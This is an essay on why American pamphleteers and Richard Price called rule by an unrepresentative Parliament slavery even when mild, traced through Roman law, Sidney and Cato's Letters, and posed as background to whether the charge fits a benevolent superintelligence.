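# Why colonial writers called rule by a distant Parliament slavery, however mild, and whether the charge fits a benevolent superintelligence

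## The dispute over Parliament's power and the Roman idea of a slave

Between 1764 and 1778, writers in Britain's North American colonies argued that a people living under a legislature it cannot control lives in slavery, even if the legislature is gentle. Two Dissenting ministers (Protestants outside the Church of England), the Welshman Richard Price and the Englishman Joseph Priestley, made the same case from inside Britain. By slavery these writers meant subjection to a will that one does not control. They did not mean chattel slavery, the legal ownership of human beings as property, though they lived alongside it. Rabushka, in *A Tax Revolt, First and Foremost*, puts the enslaved at more than a fifth of the American population in 1775. Since 2023 philosophers have asked whether the same complaint would hold against a well-meaning superintelligence that governed people, where a superintelligence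 is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains.

The dispute began over money. The thirteen colonies, with about 2.4 million inhabitants in 1775, elected their own assemblies, which by mid-century controlled public spending in most of them. They sent no members to the Parliament in London. Britain had come out of the Seven Years' War (1756–63) with Canada, a large debt and an army to keep in America, and successive ministries wanted the colonists to pay part of the cost.

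### The acts of Parliament, 1764 to 1774

The Sugar Act of 1764 halved the duty on molasses from the French West Indies, which had been sixpence a gallon since 1733. Merchants had largely avoided the old duty by smuggling or bribery. Rabushka describes the new rate of threepence as the customary rate of bribery, but this time Parliament meant to collect the duty. The act also widened the powers of the admiralty courts, which sat without juries. Stephen Hopkins, the governor of Rhode Island, explained in *The Rights of the Colonies Examined* (1764) that a customs officer could seize a merchant's lawful cargo in Georgia and have the case tried in Halifax, fifteen hundred miles away. The owner would have to follow it there and find sureties among strangers. Even if he won, he could recover no damages if the judge certified that the officer had had probable cause.

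Parliament then passed the Stamp Act on 22 March 1765, to take effect on 1 November. It taxed newspapers, legal documents and, as an encyclopedia entry on *The Declaratory Act* notes, even dice and playing cards. Parliament was now taxing transactions inside the colonies, not just trade at the ports. Fierce protests led it to repeal the tax on 18 March 1766, but it passed the Declaratory Act the same day, as the American Battlefield Trust's *An Act Repealing the Stamp Act* records.

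The Declaratory Act raised no revenue and changed nobody's daily life. The text, reproduced in Teaching American History's *The Declaratory Act*, declares the colonies "subordinate unto, and dependent upon" the Crown and Parliament and asserts a power to bind them by law "in all cases whatsoever". Parliament had used the same general language about Ireland in 1719. The act matters more to the argument over slavery than any of the taxes because it claimed a power without exercising it, so a colonist who objected to it could not have been objecting to any burden it imposed.

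In 1767 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Charles Townshend, tried again to tax the colonies, this time with import duties on glass, paper, paint and tea. He had some reason to expect little protest, because Benjamin Franklin had told the House of Commons the year before that Americans objected to "internal" taxes, such as stamps, and not to duties on trade. Townshend thought the distinction was nonsense but was willing to go along with it. According to Smith, in *A Misunderstanding, the Townshend Act, and More Trouble in the American Colonies*, Franklin had put the American position badly. Most colonial spokesmen accepted duties that regulated trade but rejected any meant to raise revenue, as Townshend's openly were. The money was also to pay the salaries of governors and judges. In most colonies the assemblies had paid these until then, and they could withhold a governor's salary if they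 disliked his conduct. Paying the salaries from the new duties, small as they were, therefore removed one of the few controls the colonists had.

Parliament dropped most of the Townshend duties in 1770 but kept the one on tea, at threepence a pound. The Tea Act of 1773 made tea cheaper. It let the East India Company, which held the British monopoly on the tea trade, ship directly to America and sell through its own agents, and it refunded the duties the company paid when the tea landed in Britain. The American duty remained, so colonists who bought the company's tea would save money but still pay Parliament's tax. In December 1773 a crowd in Boston threw the tea from three ships into the harbour.

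Parliament responded harshly to the destruction of tea in Boston. The Coercive Acts of 1774 closed the town's port until it paid for the tea. They let the king appoint the upper house of the Massachusetts legislature, restricted town meetings, and allowed the governor to send officials accused of capital crimes elsewhere for trial. They also gave governors more power to quarter troops. Parliament had rewritten a colony's constitution without the colony's agreement, using the power it had claimed in the Declaratory Act of 1766.

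### How light the taxes were

Until 1774, Parliament's defenders had a good case that the colonists were among the least burdened subjects in the empire. Sebastian Galiani and Gustavo Torrens, whose research is summarised in NBER's *1776 Was More About Representation Than Taxation*, report that residents of Britain paid an average of 26 shillings a year in tax and New Englanders paid one. In *Economic Causes and Consequences of the American Revolution*, McCloskey (2025) cites Ben Baack's survey of historians' estimates from the 1940s to the 1970s, which put the colonial tax burden per head at two to four per cent of the British one. A table from San José State University gives tax per head as $5.76 for Great Britain in 1765, 22 cents for Massachusetts and 10 cents for Virginia.

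These figures may not be independent evidence, since $5.76 is about 26 times 22 cents, the same ratio as in the shilling figures and in the historian Robert Palmer's estimate, which Smith quotes. Rabushka, who studied taxation colony by colony, says more cautiously that British burdens were ten or more times heavier. It seems safe to say that a colonist paid less than a tenth of what a Briton paid, and probably nearer a twenty-fifth. Poverty does not explain the gap. An estimate given with the San José State table puts colonial incomes at $60 to $100 a head, among the highest in the world, so even the Massachusetts figure is well under half of one per cent of income. In Ireland, where incomes were about half as large, people paid nearly seven times as much as in Massachusetts.

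Hopkins thought averages understated the burden on Rhode Island. His colony imported about 1,150,000 gallons of foreign molasses a year to make rum. At threepence a gallon, the duty came to £14,375, which was more coin, he said, than the colony had ever held at one time, and 24 shillings for every man in it. That is close to the average Briton's total tax bill, though Hopkins counted only men and the British figure covers everyone. He predicted that the duty would either end the trade or drain the colony of money. Neither quite happened. Parliament cut the rate to a penny in 1766, and Rabushka finds that the Sugar Act raised considerable revenue over the next decade, so the trade must have continued. The Stamp Act and the Townshend duties, by contrast, cost more to administer than they raised.

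So hardship does not explain the language. Some colonists did plead hardship, Hopkins at length, but he and others used the word slavery for any tax Parliament might lay, including taxes nobody had yet paid. This was not simply hyperbole, given what the word meant to people with a classical education.

### A slave in Roman law

In a second-century textbook that the emperor Justinian's lawyers adapted in the sixth century, the Roman jurist Gaius divided all human beings into the free and slaves. He also divided them into people in their own power and people in someone else's. A slave was in the power of a master. Slavery was a legal status that did not depend on how the master behaved.

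Roman masters commonly let a slave run a shop and keep his earnings in a fund that Roman law called the *peculium*. Such a slave might eat better than a poor citizen and go for years without an order or a blow. But the fund still belonged to the master, who could take it back whenever he pleased. The slave held all his comforts by permission, and they did not become rights even if a kind master went on giving permission for forty years. If anything, the master's kindness shows his power, because he could be generous in this way only if he could also have refused.

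The contemporary philosopher Philip Pettit illustrates the same idea in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. He imagines a person for whom every door is open, with a doorkeeper who can shut any door at his own discretion. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts one, the person's ability to walk through whichever door he likes still depends on the doorkeeper's will.

The historian Quentin Skinner calls this way of thinking liberty as independence, and traces it from Roman sources into English politics. Two English writers who held it mattered especially to the colonists. The earlier was Algernon Sidney, a republican whom Charles II's government beheaded for treason in 1683. Sidney had been writing a reply to Sir Robert Filmer, who held that kings have unlimited power from God and that the greatest liberty in the world is to live under a monarch. The reply, *Discourses Concerning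 Government*, appeared in print in 1698, and its fifth section is headed "To depend upon the Will of a Man is Slavery". Sidney wrote there that liberty "solely consists in an independency upon the Will of another", and that a slave is a man who can dispose of neither his person nor his goods and enjoys everything at his master's will.

Sidney then extended the Roman definition from individuals to nations. He said that a people who hold what they enjoy only by the grace of a prince, who may revoke it, are enslaved, or else there is no such thing as a slave. Free nations, in his view, were governed by laws they made themselves. Filmer had argued that a king has every reason to treat his people well because his welfare is tied to theirs. Sidney answered with the examples of Nero and Caligula. If someone replied that these men were wicked or mad, then other princes might be too, and when a prince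 did rule well, the credit belonged to the man and not to the office.

The other work that carried the idea was *Cato's Letters*, a series of newspaper essays that John Trenchard and Thomas Gordon published in London in the early 1720s. In number 62, *An Enquiry into the Nature and Extent of Liberty*, Gordon wrote that to be free is to live on one's own terms, and that slavery is "to live at the mere mercy of another". He paid more attention than Sidney to the uncertainty, dread and loss of courage that such a life causes. He also gave practical reasons why an absolute ruler's good intentions are worth little. The ruler hears only what his ministers choose to tell him, and they plunder the people in his name without his knowledge. These reasons depend on how royal courts work and would not apply to a perfectly informed prince with honest ministers, but his subjects would still be slaves by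 Sidney's definition because they would hold everything by his grace.

Gordon used his terms inconsistently. The same essay opens by defining liberty as a man's power over his own actions, then describes civil government as a partial restraint on natural liberty. This is much closer to the rival view that liberty is the absence of restraint, and that a person is unfree only when something actually hinders or coerces him. In *Conflicting ideas of liberty*, a review of Skinner's latest book in Engelsberg Ideas, David Wootton finds that a number of eighteenth-century writers combined the two views, whereas Skinner would have them choose one or the other.

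Both works had devoted readers in America. Thomas Jefferson ranked Sidney and John Locke as the two leading sources of American ideas about political liberty, according to Liberty Fund's *Sidney, Filmer & Locke on Monarchical Power*. Hopkins copied Sidney's definition of a slave near the start of his 1764 pamphlet, before discussing molasses.

### The argument in three steps

Without the rhetoric, the colonial argument is short:

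1. A slave is someone who lives at another's will.
2. The colonists live at Parliament's will.
3. So the colonists are slaves.

The argument doesn't depend on how Parliament behaves, so evidence of low taxes doesn't refute it. Rejecting the conclusion requires denying one of the first two steps, and different defenders of Parliament denied different ones.

Some disputed the first, arguing that a person is unfree only when actually hindered, so someone whom nobody is hindering is free, whatever powers others hold in reserve. Samuel Johnson, the lexicographer, had a further reason to argue this. In his 1775 pamphlet he described sovereignty as a power that "admits no restrictions", according to Liberty Fund's *Taxation no Tyranny and its Responses*, and he thought every government must contain such a power somewhere. He could therefore hardly deny that the colonists lived at Parliament's will.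 He had to deny that this made them slaves, or concede that everyone living under a government is a slave.

Other defenders accepted something like the Roman definition but attacked the second step. They argued that members of Parliament represented all British subjects, whether or not they had a vote, so Parliament's will was not *another's* will. This reply raises a real difficulty, because nobody who lives under a government is wholly his own master. As Wootton points out, the idea of liberty as independence therefore needs a further rule, that the decisions of a body a person helped to elect count as his own. Whether the colonists were slaves in the Roman sense then depends on which bodies qualify.

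The American writers and their British allies held to both steps, and after March 1766 they could support the second by quoting the Declaratory Act. They argued that if the Act was good law, Americans were slaves, but they did not concede that Parliament had the right it claimed. It is less clear that all of them could consistently hold the first step in its full strength. Hopkins granted that some authority had to regulate the trade of the whole empire, that this authority was Parliament, and that the colonists must obey it cheerfully. In return he asked that the colonies have notice of new measures and a hearing through their agents, which is much less than control. He also wrote, with gratitude, that Britain had until lately treated the colonies in a "parental" way, as suited their "dependent, though free" condition. Roman law allowed for such a condition, since a grown son in his father's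 power was a free man, but Sidney's definition, which Hopkins had quoted a few pages before, does not.

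## The American pamphleteers: a slave with a good master is still a slave

After copying out Sidney's definition, Hopkins still had to answer the objection that the members of Parliament were mostly respectable landowners with no particular wish to ruin Rhode Island. He stated it generously in *The Rights of the Colonies Examined* (reproduced by Teaching American History), supposing that the people laying the taxes were men "of the highest character for their wisdom, justice, and integrity" who would never deal unfairly with anyone. He said he really believed this, but that it made no difference, because someone who must obey another's will "is as really a slave though he may have a good master" as he would be with a bad one.

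Hopkins added that a good master is of even less use to a nation than to a man, because a nation goes on indefinitely and will have other masters later. He also predicted that the tax burden would grow. Parliament need not take from Britons what it took from Americans, so candidates for the House of Commons would win votes by promising to shift more of the burden to Americans. The taxes would go into the supply bill, which the Lords and the king could not alter. Hopkins thought that not even Parliament could stop this, since the voters would elect only men who served their interest.

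These are two different claims, and American writers rarely kept them apart. The structural claim is that people who live under a power they do not control are slaves, however it is used. The predictive claim is that whoever holds such a power will sooner or later abuse it. Parliament's good conduct is no evidence against the structural claim and only weak evidence against the predictive one, because Hopkins's forecast could come true even if the members were decent, so long as they answered only to British voters.

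Hopkins also thought the colonists worse off than a conquered country that pays tribute, a comparison that doesn't quite fit the structural claim. The conquered country owes a fixed sum, raises it as it likes, and owns whatever is left. But it never agreed to the tribute, so if lack of consent were the whole complaint, it would be no better off than Rhode Island. Hopkins seems to object here that nothing limits what Parliament may take.

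### Otis: good intentions and bad information

Earlier in 1764, the Boston lawyer James Otis had argued in *The Rights of the British Colonies Asserted and Proved* that anyone who takes property from him without his consent "deprives me of my liberty, and makes me a slave", and that no law can make this just. He also wrote that if a man does not assess his own taxes, in person or by deputy, his liberty is gone or at the mercy of others.

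Otis was even more generous about motives than Hopkins. He wrote that it would be impudent and disloyal to suspect the king and Parliament of anything but the purest intentions of which human nature is capable. He accepted that George Grenville, the minister behind the Sugar Act, wanted "ease" and "quiet" for the colonies. But Grenville might still have "taken away our fish and given us a stone", because he did not know what he was doing. Otis complained that earlier ministers had taken their American news from any "vagabond stroller" who had ridden through the colonies to escape his creditors. Some of these advisers, he said, knew no more about America than about "the regions in Jupiter and Saturn".

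Otis wrote in the pamphlet's opening chapter that only God has a clear right to absolute power, because only God is "omniscient as well as omnipotent". Tyrants, he said, had become gods by persuading the crowd that they knew everything, so that it would seem right for them to be able to do anything. He thought no single mortal should hold such power, even one "ever so well inclined". In his view, supreme power on earth belongs to the people, who give it to rulers only in trust, on condition that the rulers constantly seek the people's good. The people can depose rulers who prove incorrigible.

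Otis and Hopkins therefore had different reasons for distrusting a well-meaning ruler. Hopkins held that a master's virtues are irrelevant to whether his servant is a slave. Otis objected that even a good ruler makes mistakes, and he allowed an exception only for God, who makes none.

Otis argued that Parliament's taxes make slaves of people it does not represent, yet he told his readers to pay them. Parliament's power, he wrote, was "uncontroulable, but by themselves, and we must obey", and resisting it by force was high treason. He expected Parliament to repeal a bad act once somebody had explained the mistake. He also expected judges to declare void any act that plainly broke natural law, since even Parliament cannot make two and two equal five. He asked for American members at Westminster but wanted to keep the colonial assemblies, because a distant Parliament could never judge local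 conditions as well as they could.

American members of Parliament would have given the colonists some share in the power that bound them. But Otis thought the colonists had to obey Parliament even without such members, and in the meantime their only protection was Parliament's conscience and the opinions of the king's judges. Sidney would have called that living by someone else's grace. Otis might have answered that a ruler bound by natural law is not a master, even if nobody below him can enforce that law. That position is respectable, but it gives up much of the structural claim. Otis was also sure that Americans, if offered independence, would rather stay subject to Britain on any terms short of "absolute slavery".

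### Dickinson's free people

John Dickinson put the structural claim most carefully. He was a lawyer who had trained at the Middle Temple in London and sat in the assemblies of Delaware and Pennsylvania. His *Letters from a Farmer in Pennsylvania* (reprinted in 1903) attacked the Townshend duties in the voice of a countryman addressing his neighbours. The twelve weekly letters began in the *Pennsylvania Chronicle* in December 1767, and R. T. H. Halsey, who introduced the reprint, says that almost every colonial newspaper copied them. Editions followed in London, with a preface by Franklin, and in Dublin. Lord Hillsborough, the minister for the colonies, told Franklin that the letters were well written and their doctrines extremely wild.

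The central passage is in Letter VII. Dickinson asks his readers to suppose that the colonies could pay the new duties "with the utmost ease" and that Parliament would spend the money on the fairest purposes conceivable. He says they should still abhor the act. He defines a free people as those who live under a government "so constitutionally checked and controuled" that there is proper provision against unreasonable or inequitable rule, rather than those "over whom government is reasonably and equitably exercised".

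On this definition, two peoples could pay the same taxes and obey the same laws, yet only one would be free, because of what the other's government could later do to it. A long run of kind governors wouldn't count as a provision, because nothing would oblige the next one to be kind. Dickinson made the point again in Letter XII, conceding that several of the king's ministers were good men and friends of America. He asked whether the colonies should grant a good minister anything that they would deny a bad one. Ministers do not last long, and a bad one might follow the Earl of Shelburne.

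The reason the checks matter so much is less obvious. The definition describes them as a provision *against* bad government, which suggests that the real evil is insecurity, and that checks are valuable because nothing else is reliable. Dickinson leaned this way in Letter VI, on the duties that Parliament charged on American goods entering Britain. The colonists had no say over these duties either, but he saw no danger in them, because British consumers paid most of the cost and, if Britain re-exported the goods, the duties would hurt her own trade, "and this is our check against her acting arbitrarily in this respect". Dickinson therefore counted Britain's self-interest as a check. Sidney, by contrast, had refused to accept such protection as liberty when Filmer argued that a king's interest protects his subjects.

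By the end of Letter VII, however, Dickinson was arguing as strictly as Sidney. He argued that people taxed without their own consent or that of their representatives are slaves, and that Americans were taxed in this way. He concluded, "I speak it with grief", that Americans were slaves. He took the first premise from William Pitt, who had told the Commons during the Stamp Act debates that Americans would have been slaves without the right to grant their own money. The conclusion would still follow if Parliament had somehow guaranteed Americans security against unreasonable taxes.

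Dickinson was more concrete in Letter IX about what a check is. Free peoples, he said, keep "the purse strings" in their own hands, so that their officials depend on them. London had long instructed its governors to obtain permanent salaries from the assemblies, and the assemblies had nearly always refused, because they knew how little attention their complaints would get otherwise. Rulers, he argued, cannot follow an argument that opposes their own wishes, but once it is in their interest to follow it, "a wonderful light is instantly thrown on the matter". Townshend's plan to pay governors and judges out of the duties would end their dependence on the assemblies. Dickinson, who owned slaves himself, asked whether anyone could imagine a more complete slavery than that of a people who pay for courts, a government and a standing army that are all "without the least dependance upon them".

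Dickinson expected that once the duties had made American posts worth having, America would see the same excessive pensions and appointments of outsiders as Ireland. The Irish revenue that the crown could lawfully spend on pensions came to at most £15,000 a year, and probably less than half that. In December 1765 the Irish House of Commons heard a motion that put pensions at £158,685 over the previous two years, at least five times the lawful fund. Dickinson also noted that most offices in Ireland had gone to outsiders.

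### Why a small tax was more alarming than a large one

Some readers must have thought the duties on paper and glass were too small to worry about. Dickinson called this "a fatal error". Their smallness was "the very circumstance most alarming to me", because he thought the act's sponsors would not have gone to so much trouble for so little money unless they wanted to set a precedent.

He used the accounts to argue this in Letter XI. When merchants exported these goods from Britain, the government refunded duties already paid on most of them. The refund, called a drawback, was usually exactly double the new American duty. Parliament could therefore have raised more money with half a dozen lines that stopped the refunds and left its officers at home to collect the difference. Instead it created a board of customs commissioners that cost between four and five thousand pounds a year. The existing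 American customs service cost £7,600 a year, and over thirty years it had sent home less than £1,900 a year on average.

The sums suggest that Townshend wanted more than revenue, but they don't prove that he wanted a precedent for larger taxes. After Franklin's testimony, he had reason to think Americans would accept duties at the ports, and he wanted a fund for governors' salaries. He might have produced the same wasteful act for those reasons alone.

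Still, precedents mattered a great deal. Britain had no single written constitution that listed Parliament's powers, so lawyers argued about them partly from what Parliament had done before without objection. Dickinson recalled that supporters of the Stamp Act had cited the statute that set up the colonial post office and another on the recovery of debts, although neither had much to do with a stamp tax. If the colonists paid the duty on glass without protest, a later minister could cite their silence as evidence that Parliament had the right to tax them.

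Dickinson also explained why peoples put up with this. Small violations of their rights are spread over so many people that each person hardly feels them. The profit goes to a few, who feel it keenly and keep pressing for more. Nations "are not apt to think until they feel", and by the time they feel the weight, they have submitted so often that submission looks like the law. People also submit more readily when a tax is hard to see. A shopper who buys taxed glass pays one price and doesn't know how much of it is duty. Dickinson said that Nero won credit with the Romans by moving a tax on slave sales from the buyer to the seller, who simply raised his price.

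Dickinson took his examples from history. The Spanish *Cortes*, an assembly much like Parliament, once let a king who was fighting the Moors raise extra money without summoning it, for that emergency only. Later kings asked for the same favour until they no longer needed the *Cortes* at all. Henry VII of England kept fifty archers as a bodyguard. By 1684 the king's standing force was 4,000 men, and Dickinson believed that by his own day it had grown to more than seventy regiments. The excise began as a temporary emergency tax in the civil wars of the 1640s, and by his time it had spread to salt, candles, leather, soap and coffee.

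Dickinson picked these cases because the power in them had grown. He did not look for small grants of power that stayed small, so his examples cannot show how likely growth is. He also admitted that the evils Englishmen had feared from the army and the excise had not yet come about. He answered that people should ask what a measure is likely to lead to "in the nature of things", since a fire can ruin the inside of a house before anyone outside sees a flame. This is reasonable as caution, but it makes his forecast very hard to refute, because any year without visible harm can be explained by saying the harm does not show yet.

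He did not want a revolt. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, summarises his advice as petition first, then peaceful disobedience, and force only if both have failed. He thought early opposition was the best way to keep the empire together, because a people that lets its grievances pile up goes too far when it finally acts. He suggested that if earlier parliaments had settled their disputes with the crown one at a time, the English might never have got rid of both Charles I and the monarchy.

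In Letter VII, Dickinson makes another argument about small taxes, one that doesn't depend on the taxes growing. If Parliament has a right to take a penny, he argues, it has a right to take a million, "For where does their right stop?" Once Parliament has that right, whether Americans keep their money depends "no longer on *us*, but on *them*", and this is already true when they pay the penny.

### Hamilton, Congress and Paine

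By the end of 1774 it had become much harder to describe Parliament as a mild master, because it had closed the port of Boston and rewritten the constitution of Massachusetts. That winter Alexander Hamilton, still a student in New York, wrote *A Full Vindication of the Measures of the Congress*. It defended the first Continental Congress and its boycott of British trade against Samuel Seabury, an Anglican clergyman who posed as a farmer in his pamphlets.

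Hamilton thought it ridiculous to say that Americans were quarrelling over threepence a pound on tea. The "only distinction between freedom and slavery", he wrote, is whether a man lives under laws to which he or his representative has consented, or under the will of another. He gave this principle one paragraph, then spent many pages on what Parliament would do with its power. He argued that most people are glad to move their burdens onto their neighbours, and that the British had heavy burdens to move. Even the Romans, who were famous for justice, had plundered their provinces. He warned farmers that if they gave way over tea, they might end up paying four shillings in the pound on their land, ten shillings a year for each wagon wheel, and a tax on every kiss their daughters received.

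The kisses were a joke, but Hamilton also argued seriously to the farmers that colonial taxes were low because their own assemblies had set them. That seems right, and it makes the low taxes poor evidence of how gently Parliament would tax the colonists if it could, because Parliament had hardly tried before the 1760s. What happened after 1764 doesn't settle the matter either. Parliament backed down over the Stamp Act, cut the molasses duty and dropped most of the Townshend duties, so the burden did not grow as Hopkins had said it must. But it backed down under pressure from riots and boycotts, and nobody knows how it would have treated obedient colonists.

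In a sequel the next year, Hamilton put both claims into one sentence, without saying which one his argument depended on. Americans, he wrote, could have no security while they had no part in making the laws that bound them and while it might be in the interest of their "uncontrolled legislators" to oppress them.

The second Continental Congress did much the same in July 1775, after the war had started, in its Declaration of the Causes and Necessity of Taking Up Arms, which Dickinson and Thomas Jefferson both helped draft. Congress quoted Parliament's claim to bind the colonies in all cases and asked, "What is to defend us against so enormous, so unlimited a power?" It said that Americans chose none of the men who claimed this power and had no control over them. It added that these men were exempt from the laws they made for America, and that every pound of American revenue would reduce their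 own taxes. This repeats Hopkins's forecast of 1764, and Congress placed it directly after the structural point as though the two were the same kind of argument.

Thomas Paine left out the forecast and rested the charge of slavery on the words of the Declaratory Act. He published the first of his *Crisis* papers in December 1776, when Washington's army had just retreated across New Jersey and seemed about to dissolve. Britain, he wrote, had an army to enforce her tyranny and had declared a right to bind Americans in all cases whatsoever. If being bound that way "is not slavery, then is there not such a thing as slavery upon earth". Sidney had said almost the same about peoples who hold everything by a prince's grace. Paine added that the very expression was impious, because such unlimited power "can belong only to God". Otis had also reserved such power to God, but he gave God's omniscience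 as the reason, while Paine gave no reason.

### How much work each claim does

Suppose the colonists had known for certain that Parliament would never charge more than the duties of 1767 and would always spend the money well. The argument from precedent would have failed, since it matters only if more taxes are coming. Hopkins's forecast about British elections and nearly all of Hamilton's pamphlet would have failed too. Hopkins's sentence about the good master, Dickinson's argument about the penny, and Paine's argument would have survived, and they are enough to support the word slavery. But they probably would not have persuaded many farmers to stop buying British cloth, let alone to join an army.

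If the colonists had made only the prediction and not the structural claim, they would have had an excellent reason to fear the future, but they could not have said that they were slaves already. They would also have had to accept any arrangement that reliably kept taxes low, even one that gave them no say. Dickinson's insistence that even easy and well-spent taxes deserved abhorrence would have made no sense.

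So the structural claim explains why the pamphleteers called their present condition slavery, and the predictive claim explains why anyone should take great risks to escape it. Most of them probably didn't separate the two. In Letter IX, for example, Dickinson supposes that "extreme lenity" will prevail in the government "through all future ages", but in the same sentence he warns of "innumerable acts of injustice" by judges who do not depend on the people.

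The colonists' behaviour in 1766 suggests that the prediction, or at least the actual taxes, moved them more than the bare existence of the power. They greeted the repeal of the Stamp Act with what Halsey calls outbursts of joy, although on the same day Parliament had passed the Declaratory Act, which claimed far more power than a tax on newspapers had. Dickinson wrote in Letter VIII that Parliament had merely planted "a barren tree" that cast a shade over the colonies and bore no fruit. But if uncontrolled power is slavery in itself, the colonists were already enslaved when they celebrated, even if the act bore no fruit.

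In Dickinson's defense, Parliament could claim the power to tax America, but to exercise it, it needed merchants to pay and local people to put up with the collectors. As long as the colonists refused, Parliament had only a claim, but paying the duties of 1767 would turn that claim into a real power. That would explain why Dickinson was calmer about the Declaratory Act than about the duty on glass, and why he thought the ministry needed only "a precedent" from the colonies. But if this is right, the Declaratory Act is a weaker example of power that enslaves without anyone using it than Paine made it sound.

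### The feared plot

Few of these writers can have believed for long that Parliament was benevolent. The historian Bernard Bailyn read the period's pamphlets for a modern edition, and in *The Ideological Origins of the American Revolution* (1967) he reported that many colonists believed in a deliberate conspiracy. They saw the taxes, the dependent judges and the troops in Boston as parts of one plan by corrupt ministers to destroy liberty in America and then in Britain. Bailyn traced this belief largely to English opposition writers such as Trenchard and Gordon. He thought the fear was sincere and central to the Revolution. But he also found that officials in London were equally sure that a few Americans were plotting to break up the empire, so a sincere belief in a plot didn't show that the plot existed.

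In Dickinson's version, most members of Parliament were innocent but inattentive, and a "factious great man" could take advantage of that. He told the story of a Captain Cole, whose employers traded to Carolina. Cole could not fill his ship because other vessels were buying up the rice for Portugal, so he persuaded a member of Parliament to slip a clause into an unrelated bill about wine duties, requiring Carolina rice to go only to Britain. Cole got his cargo, and the nation lost a valuable trade. The story fits the structural claim because nobody in it wished the colonists harm, and people with no voice in a legislature can suffer as much from its carelessness as from its malice.

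Dickinson did look for someone to blame for the Townshend duties, though, and was sure that Grenville and his party had devised them. In fact, Grenville had been out of office since 1765, and Townshend had introduced the duties. Hamilton went further in 1774 and called British policy a "system of slavery" that was the product of "mature deliberation".

The pamphleteers qualified their trust in Parliament, so their passages about good masters are weak evidence that people who really trusted a ruler would have resented being in his power. Dickinson supposed that Parliament would spend the money fairly, but added in the same sentence that he hoped to prove the contrary before he finished. Otis said outright that he believed in the pure intentions of both king and Parliament, but he also wrote that every good subject is bound to believe the king means no wrong, so his praise was at least partly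 a matter of duty. Hopkins said that he believed in Parliament's integrity, then explained why its members would act against American interests anyway. Their argument can still be valid even if they granted the ruler's goodness only for the sake of argument.

The early writers did more or less trust Parliament with one uncontrolled power, its authority over trade. Hopkins and Otis both accepted it. Dickinson wrote in Letter VI that the colonies had no privilege they should defend more earnestly than this authority, and that they should submit when they could not tell whether an act was meant to regulate trade or to raise money. The laws of trade decided where Americans could sell their rice and buy their paper, and Americans had no vote on them. By Sidney's definition, and by Hopkins's sentence about good masters, this was slavery too, but none of the three called it that. In his last letter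 Dickinson even described himself as an enthusiast for the "perpetual dependance of these colonies on their mother-country", provided it rested on mutual benefit and affection. Hamilton saw the difficulty by 1775. Although the king also lived three thousand miles away, Hamilton thought the colonies owed their dependence to him alone, and denied that Parliament had any right to legislate for America without American consent.

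## Richard Price: a people without control over its laws is enslaved

The American pamphleteers took their definition of slavery from older books and wrote mostly about duties, salaries and precedents. Price, who had already published on annuities, the national debt and moral philosophy, began his *Observations on the Nature of Civil Liberty* (1776) with a general theory of liberty and then applied it to America. He thought the colonial charters favoured the Americans, but he set them aside because he wanted to know what "reason and equity, and the rights of humanity" allowed.

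Price's pamphlet came out in February 1776, five months before the Declaration of Independence, and reached a fifth edition by the middle of March. That month the City of London's council thanked him and voted him the freedom of the City. Other readers accused him of attacking all government. He explained himself in *Additional Observations on the Nature and Value of Civil Liberty* (1777), and a year later he reissued both works, with corrections, as *Two Tracts on Civil Liberty*.

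### Four kinds of liberty

Price distinguished physical, moral, religious and civil liberty. Physical liberty is the self-determination that makes someone an agent, so that his actions are his own and not the effects of an outside cause. Moral liberty is the power to follow one's own sense of right and wrong. Religious liberty is the power to practise the religion one thinks best and follow one's own conscience. Civil liberty is the power of a whole society to govern itself by laws it makes itself.

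Price saw one idea in all four kinds of liberty, which he called self-direction or self-government. A different force can defeat it in each case. An outside cause can move a man as springs move a machine, passion can overpower his reason, and a church can impose a creed on him. In the civil case, the force is "any will distinct from that of the Majority of a Community" that claims a power to make the community's laws and dispose of its property. Price said this marks the line between liberty and slavery, and he doubted that anyone could draw it more precisely.

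Price thought slavery came in degrees, whereas under Roman law a person either was a slave or was not. In his view, any restraint on self-government brought in slavery to the same extent. Many of his British readers had no vote and couldn't see why Americans should be better off. He told them that they were "only enslaved partially", because many of their neighbours elected members of Parliament. Americans elected none, so they would be enslaved totally if they submitted.

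The civil case doesn't quite match the other three. A man who follows his conscience both gives the order and obeys it, but some of the people who must obey a majority's law voted against it. Price had written that in a free state "every man is his own Legislator", and his opponents protested loudly. In 1777 he explained that he meant every independent agent should have a share in the government, either in person or through a representative he has a free vote in choosing. A share is much less than control. An outvoted citizen is his own legislator only if the majority's decisions somehow count as his, which Price assumed more than he argued for. He did limit what a majority may do, since he thought nobody should interfere with a person who is not harming others.

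Price also left it unclear who counts as an independent agent. In a 1776 edition he wrote that liberty is most perfect in small states where "every member" can vote in person. By 1778 he had changed this to "every independent agent", which could exclude people who depend on others for their living.

Price also revised his definition of civil liberty. In 1776 he defined a free society as one not subject to "any extraneous will or power". In the later text, it is one not subject to a power that its people have no part in appointing or directing, and "over which they have no controul". The first wording seems to condemn any authority above the single state, which Price did not want. In the same pamphlet he had proposed that the states of Europe end their wars by setting up a senate of representatives from all of them, which would settle disputes and command their joint forces but leave their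 internal affairs alone. He thought that making one state supreme over the rest would be an "ignominious slavery" and worse than the wars. Both arrangements put a power above the separate states, but under the revised definition only the second is slavery, because the subordinate states have no say in it.

### A free government and a mild one

Dickinson had said that checks on a government, rather than its good behavior, make a people free. Price turned this into a general distinction between a free government and a government under which people happen to enjoy freedom. Even under the worst despot, he said, people may for a time speak, worship and trade as they like, but only because whoever is in office is mild. He called such freedom "an indulgence of a precarious nature, and of little importance". He held that private people in the power of masters are not free, "however equitably and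 kindly they may be treated", and that the same is strictly true of communities.

Price explained the point by comparing liberty with virtue. Someone who does an honest thing is an honest man only if he has a settled character that keeps him acting honestly. In the same way, Price said, a community that has its liberty at the moment is free only if its constitution makes that liberty secure, which requires that no power exists that can take it away.

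The comparison can be read in two ways. On one reading, a mild despot's subjects are unfree because the mildness may stop. On the other, the source of the good conduct matters, however reliable the conduct is. Nobody would call a boy honest just because his father always stops him from stealing. Price's word "precarious" suggests the first reading. The second fits better with his statement that liberty which any human power gives a people, and can recall at pleasure, "changes its nature, and becomes a species of slavery".

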